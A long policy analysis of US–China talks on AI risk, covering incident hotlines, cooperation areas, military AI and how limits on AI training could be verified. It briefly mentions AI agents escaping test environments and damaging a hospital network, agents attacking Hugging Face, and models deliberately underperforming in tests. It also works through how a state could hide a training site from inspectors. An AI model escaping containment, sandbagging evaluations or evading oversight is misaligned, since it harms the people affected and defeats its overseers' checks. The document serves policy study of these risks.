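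But the chip dispute affects the AI talks whether or not it is on their agenda. Washington issued the remote-access rule only three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said in Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over the rule to keep relations from deteriorating further. The summit went ahead, and Beijing welcomed Trump warmly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule made Chinese officials less willing to share technical information.

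Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks that the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Trump's remarks at a press conference on 20 November support this view. According to Global Times, he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, that "whoever wins SI wins", and that the limits on advanced chips would remain. China may accept such an arrangement for incident alerts, which would help it too, but it has much less reason to accept limits on its own models while Washington restricts the chips needed to train them.

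### Between Shenzhen and Miami

The next AI exchange was due by November. The Korea Times read the fact sheet's wording as apparently referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, a conversation between the two presidents was enough to meet the deadline. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials. If no such session took place, the details of the channel have to be worked out elsewhere.

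Talks on trade have moved faster than talks on AI. The two governments created a Board of Trade at the same May summit where they agreed to talk about AI. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture was due to meet soon after, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the newspaper that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that easy results can build trust. Pursuing those results can also take up the time of the few officials whom both leaders listen to.

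Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They already have much to settle on trade. Reuters expects them to decide on the planned tariff cuts and on the truce that expires on 10 January, and Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". For AI, the most useful result would be a page setting out who calls whom and about what. Beijing could also use that page to state whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

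## Which kinds of cooperation can rivals afford?

The United States and China can cooperate on AI at acceptable risk when doing so reduces a danger to both, gives the rival little new capability and does little harm if the rival cheats. Warnings about AI accidents come close to meeting these conditions, but joint work on models often does not. A warning helps only if a company notices the accident, an official passes it on and somebody in the other capital answers. Sceptics doubt that Beijing wants cooperation much beyond such warnings while it believes it can catch up.

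### Five candidates

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways in which a safety project with a rival can backfire. The project can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper's ratings of these risks are expert judgements. It does not study how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a project could be safe mainly because it achieves little.

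The table applies the conditions to five kinds of cooperation.

| Kind of cooperation | Danger it reduces for both | What the rival could learn | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | An accident that looks like an attack | Hints about unreleased models | Little harm, unless a state believes a false excuse |
| Methods for testing models | Dangerous models that pass weak tests | Techniques that also improve performance | The rival has received advice for nothing |
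| Action against criminals and terrorists | AI-assisted attacks on either country | What the other side's police and spies can see | Some criminals stay active |
| Human control of weapons | A war that starts with a software fault | Very little | Little harm in peacetime, possibly a lost ship in combat |
| Joint safety research | Loss of control | Anything from nothing to valuable methods | Possibly hidden flaws in shared tools |

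Knight and Singer's Foreign Affairs essay "America and China Can Make AI Safer" suggests that the two countries share how they test for risks but not what they find. In a trial that measures whether a model helps people make a dangerous compound, for example, American scientists could explain how they secure the laboratory and which harmless substances they use instead of dangerous ones. They would not reveal how they persuaded the model to help. Knight and Singer would also have the two countries discuss safeguards around a model, such as content filters, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

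Bucknall and colleagues are more wary of sharing tests, because a technique that brings out a model's best performance in a test can also improve it in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" was one such technique. The two positions are compatible as long as the advice stays general. But if American testers discovered that agents attack networks much better with certain tools, and recommended those tools to Chinese testers, China's tests would improve, but its cyberattacks might too.

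Both governments have reason to act against criminals and terrorists, since neither wants a gang to shut down its hospitals. According to *China US launch AI dialogue*, Bessent said the talks agreed in May would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues note that the two countries have also agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. However, one of the most effective measures would be to stop publishing the weights of models that can attack networks. That would mostly hurt Chinese companies, which use open models to win customers abroad, so Beijing might see it as trade policy. Sharing descriptions of a gang's methods after an attack would require a smaller sacrifice, though it would reveal something about what each side can monitor.

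How much a country gives up by promising to limit its use of AI in weapons depends on when the promise applies. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl proposes a pledge for peacetime encounters. When a fighter intercepts a foreign plane or one ship shadows another, a person would have to approve any use of weapons. A few seconds' delay rarely matters if nobody is shooting. Kahl also proposes that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

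In combat, a ship that waits for human approval could lose its chance to stop a missile. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also replied to Sisson, would therefore set different rules for different systems. A person would approve or closely supervise nuclear command and lethal targeting, while some reconnaissance and supply systems could eventually run on their own. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the understanding reached in Shenzhen, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But a government that already wants its officers to make these decisions gives up little by promising that they will.

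Bucknall and colleagues find two research topics relatively safe for rivals to cooperate on. One is ways to verify claims about AI, and the other is shared protocols, which are written procedures such as a common definition of an incident. For example, a method that proves how much computing power a company used does not improve the company's models. But a rival could hide a flaw in the method and use it to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults.

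Shared infrastructure is riskier because chips bought for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Some safety techniques also have commercial uses. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots both safer and better products.

American and Chinese scientists already work together on a considerable scale. Since 2017, China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

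### How an alert would travel

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and enters a Chinese hospital's network. It starts deleting files to free up storage, which will force the hospital to close its emergency department within a day. A warning has to pass through five steps to be useful.

1. **The company notices.** It may take too long, as OpenAI did when it needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. It may also keep quiet to protect its share price.

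2. **The company tells its government.** Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA in October 2026 that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule, but it gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, and the reports go to the state, not to Washington. A federal official might learn of the hospital's problem from the news.

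3. **The government decides whether to warn its rival.** Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would send the alert when the agent entered the network. Under Chan's, it might wait until the hospital closed. An early trigger leaves more time to act but could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them.

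4. **The message reaches the right people.** Triolo says the channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulators. Sisson would alert both leaders if nuclear command was affected, but an alert about a hospital needs an engineer more urgently than a president. The recipients must also know that the message is real, so Kahl proposes agreed checks on text and voice to catch AI forgeries.

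5. **The rival responds.** Chinese officials could disconnect the network, or they could treat the message as a confession and retaliate. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical fault for an attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

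Whether Chinese officials believe the message depends largely on when it arrives. Suppose they consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect the United States to report 90 percent of accidents but also to call 45 percent of its attacks accidents once China has found them. A message that arrives after the discovery then raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 67 percent. An attacker would rarely alert its victim to an attack the victim hadn't noticed. If the United States sent the message before China noticed anything in 90 percent of accidents and 5 percent of attacks, an early message would raise the probability of an accident to about 95 percent.

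A trusted channel also makes silence suspicious. In the late case, if China finds the agent and receives no message, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to about 15 percent, yet the company may not know what its agent has done. An incident channel can therefore make a crisis worse if governments expect more of it than companies can deliver. Officials could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance not to treat silence during the first few days as evidence that an incident was deliberate.

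The two governments also need a way to ask each other questions. A 2024 Lawfare article described a hypothetical case in which China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. No American or Chinese company would have caused the incident or have a duty to report it, and the two governments might have only minutes to act.

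Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body to do most of this work. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. Companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part alongside officials. The reviews seem especially valuable, because Chinese officials would have more reason to believe a second alert if American engineers had explained the first.

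### Hotlines, locks and rules at sea

In 1967, the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up four years earlier, carried a message much like an incident alert. On 8 June, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the area and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. The message revealed only what the Soviet navy would soon see for itself, and it explained a movement that could have looked threatening. However, Johnson knew within hours what had happened, whereas governments often would not know that soon after an AI incident.

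In the early 1960s the United States also shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The United States would gain if the Soviet Union used the idea and lose almost nothing otherwise. A simple method for shutting down runaway agents might be an equally good candidate for sharing, unless it works only with detailed knowledge of how a model reasons.

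American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea that required crews to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review problems. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or end all harassment. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. But the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other cooperation stopped.

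The American experience with China is less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island. For hours, senior Chinese officials did not take American officials' calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere.

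The phone lines worked in 2023, but Chinese leaders refused to talk, evidently because they felt the United States had wronged them. An AI accident could easily cause similar anger. A written alert would avoid part of this difficulty, since the recipient can read it without agreeing to talk, but it would still be useless if nobody on duty had the authority to act.

Godek and Elmgren point to a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The agreement has lasted, but it did not prevent the 2001 collision, and China suspended the talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. An AI channel run by engineers might be less exposed to such disputes than one run by the armed forces, though China could suspend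 either.

### How much more is possible

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. VOA reported that he told a panel the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to lead soon has little reason to accept limits now. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), McGuire also thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about criminals with dangerous models.

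McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, therefore recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls. He argues that only this combination can change Beijing's thinking. But if fear of falling behind drives China, tighter controls will increase that fear, at least at first. His argument is strongest against limits on models and much weaker against incident warnings, which do not require China to stop catching up. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

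Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. He considers the statement proof that the two countries can manage risks while competing, though he helped produce it and so has reason to rate it highly. AI also changes a lot in a year. If negotiators need that long to agree on one sentence that few people would dispute, a technical procedure for alerts could be out of date before they finish it.

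Some Americans fear that Beijing will demand chips in return for talking about safety. A deal of this kind failed in 2024, and there has been no public sign of a new one in 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said there was no discussion of chip controls at the May summit. In November, Washington tightened the controls days before the leaders met again. A trade could still come later, but giving China chips in return for incident alerts would be unwise. If China needs that reward to send warnings, it probably does not value the channel enough to use it in a crisis.

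The fear of spying is harder to address. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence can create vulnerabilities or suspicions of espionage. An alert that names an unreleased model and explains how it broke into a network would reveal a great deal to a rival. Knight and Singer's rule of sharing methods but not findings does not solve this, because an alert has to share a finding. The sender could leave out the model's name and design and report only which systems the model entered, when, and how to block it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well both sides protect such information.

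Knight and Singer blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on who attended. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Knight and Singer want narrow talks, separate from other disputes, that include researchers close to government, such as members of the Chinese safety network CnAISDA. Britain's AI Security Institute could help when relations are bad. Better delegations would make meetings more useful, but a leader could still cancel one over Taiwan.

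Xiao argues that safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate. She asks Washington to stop treating every part of AI as a contest. That is a fair request, but she asks much less of Beijing, even though its refusal to take calls is also an obstacle.

In "America First Meets Safety First", Brundage and Werner give a more self-interested reason. If China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever Washington does, Americans are safer if Chinese developers know how to control it. They think a limited deal based on shared interests could suit Trump, who does not need to share China's values to make one. They also suggest that the United States pay for large-scale repairs to open-source software, which companies everywhere use. This would require no commitment from China, so there would be nothing for it to cheat on. The repairs might remove some flaws that American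 spies exploit, but they would also make the software in American hospitals safer.

### Talks outside government

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held the longest-running Track II talks, in which scholars and former officials meet but cannot bind their governments. The talks began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early meetings. The South China Morning Post reported that these meetings discussed which targets and data should be off limits for AI weapons.

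Much of the work since has been on terminology. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the participants needed parallel lists of AI terms, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts, to be sure what the other side meant. The two sides have released three reports on terminology but had not agreed on a single glossary by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). This matters because an alert about an "incident" or a "loss of control" is much less useful if the recipient defines the term differently.

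Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims that five years of these talks laid the groundwork for the 2024 nuclear statement. The talks' subject and timing are consistent with that claim, but Brookings is judging its own project, and Sullivan's account emphasizes the long negotiation between governments. Sullivan values Track II talks but thinks they cannot replace official ones.

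The participants have also produced proposals that officials could adopt. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into its cause, the action that follows, the harm and the response. Kahl would use this work to build a shared list of failures and definitions that separate accidental from intentional disruption. He also suggests announcing exercises with drone swarms in advance and exchanging documents, but not code, on how each military tests AI. Sun wants the armed forces to keep detailed records of AI errors, and crisis channels to include technical checks that can distinguish a fault from an attack. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) praises Sisson's effort but warns that strategic rivalry hinders genuine dialogue.

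## Could limits on AI development be verified?

The United States and China could probably check today that a data centre both of them know about is switched off. They could not yet check what its chips are computing without seeing secrets, but researchers have designed methods that might make this possible within a few years. Finding hidden data centres looks harder. Each country might never find a small one that the other had hidden, and each year better algorithms let a smaller site do the same work. Neither government has yet accepted a limit that would need checking.

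### What an inspector would have to see

| Limit on | Example of a rule | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training size | No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | How many chips a developer has, how long they run and whether they are training a model |
| Tested capability | No model that can break into well-defended networks alone | The finished model, honest test results and proof that nobody changed the model afterwards |
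| Automated AI research | No AI system designs its successor unsupervised | Code, experiments and the work that AI agents do inside the company |
| Deployment | No release before outside testing | Which model runs on which chips |

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to verify because training depends on chips, which are physical objects, while data and algorithms can be copied by anyone. But size is only a rough guide to danger, as DeepSeek showed when it matched Grok 3 with about a hundredth of the training compute. A limit on capability addresses the danger directly, but a model may deliberately underperform in a test, and its developer can improve it after the inspection.

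Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make cautious assumptions, for example that developers can split training across many small sites and that algorithms improve fast. Their five-year estimate is still an expert judgement about equipment that mostly doesn't exist. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after that effort, so the promise Bessent described after Shenzhen would still depend largely on trust.

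### Counting chips

An inspector trying to locate every AI chip would start at the factory. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow each new chip through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If inspectors lost track of a factory's output, the parties to the agreement could stop production there.

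The supply chain is already concentrated enough for a chip registry and inspections, but both have only been proposed, and the long Megaspeed investigation suggests how hard chips are to trace without them. China would also have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, since a count that left out Huawei's Ascend chips would be of little use to Washington. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

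Tracking new chips leaves out those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's map of data centres covers sites with only 15 percent of them, although Epoch was looking only for the largest sites.

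An agreement would therefore begin with each government declaring its chips and sites. Nobody can prove that a government has no others. But the number of chips is finite, so each chip that inspectors find at its declared site reduces the size of any project that could still be hidden.

### Could a training site be hidden?

Suppose a government secretly wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-5 and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. It allows six months, or about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, and its H100 chips reach 40 percent of their maximum speed. Each chip then performs:

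989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

The government needs 10²⁶ / (6.2 × 10²¹), or about 16,000 chips, which is less than 2 percent of the million that may be unaccounted for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 16,000 would cost roughly $500 million, which either government could easily afford.

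The site draws about 22 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten count about one kilowatt per chip, which would put the total at 16 megawatts. Both figures are above the 10 megawatts at which they report that satellites can reliably find a data centre. A site that large needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which few other buildings of its size have. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at 335 to 1,325, few enough for an intelligence agency to study each one.

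The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But seeing a building doesn't always reveal its purpose. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not identify its users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as one method among several.

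The government could also try to conceal the site by putting the chips in an old factory, where high heat and power use would be expected, or inside a data centre that openly serves customers. Spreading the training over a year would halve the number of chips to 8,000 and the power to 11 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the government could also split the work among smaller data centres. Four sites of 4,000 chips would each draw less than six megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A site for 10²⁶ FLOP is near the lower end, so a determined government could probably hide one for a while.

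Better algorithms make this easier every year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, then after one year the same project needs about 5,300 chips and 7.5 megawatts, which is below the satellite limit of 10 megawatts. After three years it needs about 600 chips and less than one megawatt. At around 1,000 chips, a data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on ordinary buildings, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. If the compute needed only halves each year, the site takes two years to fall below the satellite limit. More efficient chips would shrink the site further.

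If development continues elsewhere, a small secret project will fall behind the world's best models. But if everyone else has stopped under an agreement, a model that was ordinary a few years earlier could put the cheater ahead. An agreement could restrict research on algorithms to slow the decline in the computing power needed to train a model, but inspectors would then have to verify that restriction too.

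### Inspecting sites and training runs

At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, examine the wiring, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the flow of power and data. Much of this needs no new science. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, they can require the operator to switch them off and can fairly easily check that the chips have no power.

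Switching chips off is expensive, however, and most governments will want to keep using existing AI. Inspectors must therefore distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users). Large training runs need very fast connections between many chips, but much inference does not. Scher and Thiergart think that limiting these connections could block large training runs while allowing inference, and that existing technology would probably be enough to do this. They also see many drawbacks to the approach. A state that controls its own data centres can try to disguise training as inference.

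A developer also needs to prove that a declared training run obeyed the rules without handing over the model. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this, which would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the chips or devices on the network produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that works like a fingerprint of the software, data and model. The code doesn't reveal its contents, but the developer can't change them later without creating a mismatch.
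2. The developer sends the encrypted material to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the material matches the fingerprint. They then run agreed tests, such as repeating part of the training to see whether it gives the declared result.
4. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed.

Cryptographic commitments are a mature technology, and some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which processes data without showing it to the machine's operator. Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and the network devices still need research. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take years to spread, and a rival would have trouble trusting them because fully examining an advanced chip destroys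 it.

The neutral data centre would briefly hold both countries' most valuable models, making it an obvious target for spies. Harack and colleagues therefore call for research on how well confidential computing withstands extremely sophisticated cyberattacks. But even a perfect system would cover only the runs that developers declare.

### Spies and whistle-blowers

Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) finds that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors could not find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

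Inspectors looking for secret research would have to rely partly on interviews and informers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that interviews would be practical. Governments could reward informers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays people who report financial offences 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk much more than losing a job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the engineer's family as well.

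Governments already spy on each other's AI laboratories, but the rewards, protected channels and international search warrants among Scher's 28 methods would need new laws and agreements. Some methods may never be reliable. For example, American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work.

History suggests that large secret projects are hard to protect from spies. The Soviet Union obtained important information about the bomb despite the Manhattan Project's extraordinary security. But an AI project might involve fewer people, especially once AI systems do most of the research. That would leave fewer researchers who may have doubts and talk to a journalist, and nobody can count on a copy of a model to do so. Scher points out that automation also helps inspectors, because they can monitor an AI system far more closely than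 the law would let them monitor a person.

### When inspection is itself a threat

A government may refuse inspections even if it has no plan to cheat, because an inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating may also show a rival where the inspected state is weak and how to attack it. Harack and colleagues draw on the work of political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would catch cheating without endangering the inspected state, and for some weapons no such level exists.

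AI data centres are hard to inspect because the same building can serve civilians and the armed forces. Suppose an army uses 20,000 of a data centre's 100,000 H100s to plan operations and analyse satellite images. If inspectors are not allowed to examine the army's chips, they could miss the secret training run in the example above, which needs only 16,000. If they do examine them, they learn how much computing power the army has and where it is. A rival could use that information to choose targets in a war, or to carry out the threats of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

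Governments could reduce the problem by moving military work to separate sites, though each would then want those sites exempted. Harack and colleagues suggest monitored containers of chips that an army could move to undisclosed places, so that inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were. This idea still needs research. Private checks like those described above would help more generally, because a result of only "passed" or "failed" reveals little.

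The trade-off is also milder when a rival's spies already know what an inspector would see. Large commercial data centres are visible from space and their owners often advertise them, so inspecting them would reveal less than inspecting a military laboratory. Companies might still object in order to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, would worry about inspectors from a Chinese agency entering its building whether or not the army rented chips there.

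### What past treaties show

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles, signed in 1972, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. This worked fairly well because missile silos and submarine bases are large and take a long time to build. The same is true of a 100-megawatt data centre, but a room with eight chips would be much harder to monitor by satellite.

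The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. American inspectors also stood at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check what came out. Defending the treaty in 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that several layers of checks were enough.

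The INF Treaty is good evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but it had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. It was a total ban, which is easier to check than a limit because a single banned missile proves a violation. The missiles also had no civilian use. Even so, the inspections lasted only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

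The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of agreements without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

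The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the closest precedent for limiting AI research that could be hidden, since a biological laboratory is small and useful for both medicine and weapons. Later attempts to add inspections to the treaty failed partly because, as Harack and colleagues explain, inspectors would have had to look into the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. Governments tolerated the lack of inspections because many thought biological weapons had little military value beside nuclear ones. They are unlikely to tolerate it for AI if they believe AI could decide a war.

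States can solve hard verification problems when they want to. They spent decades working out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, however, no state has ever requested such an inspection.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, in one scholar's reading, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries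 from getting nuclear weapons. If this pattern holds for AI, China will reject any limit that preserves an American lead, even one that inspectors could reliably verify.

Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's methods offers for AI. Counting chips resembles counting uranium, but weapons-grade uranium is recognisable by its composition, while a chip that serves a chatbot is physically the same as one that trains a dangerous model.

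### Proposals to slow down or stop

Amodei's September 2026 essay called for slower AI development and set out three steps, ANI reported. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators resemble the inspectors in nuclear power plants, and they could notice if a company trained a model it had promised not to train. They would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials had reason to trust the evaluators' employers.

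According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists then signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked Washington to back international work on tools for slowing frontier AI. The request is modest, since a government can pay for tools without promising to use them. Critics of pacing replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. That is a fair concern about rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but it applies less to research on how to inspect a data centre.

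Others want a ban on developing superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe an October 2025 statement that called for one to last until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. The American Enterprise Institute objected that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. This is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but verification is meant to let both stop together.

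MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, shows what a verified halt might involve. A council led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Some research would become illegal. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100s into a monitored site. At 40 percent of maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a banned run would be impractical on a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored sites. But the same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, and inspectors might never learn that someone had done a run without the required approval.

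Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set a strict limit on training, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. The chip and power figures below use the same assumptions as the worked example.

| Largest run allowed | Proposals | H100s to reach it in six months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two | 160,000 | about 220 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | One | 1,600 | about 2.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft | 160 | about 0.2 MW |

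A limit of 10²⁷ would be the easiest to check, but it is twice the estimate for Grok 4 and would leave plenty of room for dangerous models. MIRI's limit would leave far less room, but inspectors would have to rule out secret sites with 160 chips, which no known method can do reliably. To make up for this, MIRI relies on chip tracking, spies, whistle-blowers and short-notice inspections together. Scher also expects that making the research illegal would cut work on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this guess speculative.

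Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. A reader who considers that very unlikely will find the drawbacks far too great. A halt would also leave existing AI systems in use, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already ahead of safety knowledge remains dangerous during a pause.

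Neither government wants to slow down. Trump has rejected both brakes and global regulation, and Beijing has offered no limit on its own developers.

Their refusal could also make a later limit harder to verify. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work on verification would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale checks could start. If an accident in 2028 persuaded both presidents to limit training, they might find that nobody had built the equipment and that the sites inspectors needed to find had become smaller. The two governments could develop the equipment now without agreeing to a limit. But a government that does not want a limit has little reason to help, because without the equipment it can object that a limit could not be checked.
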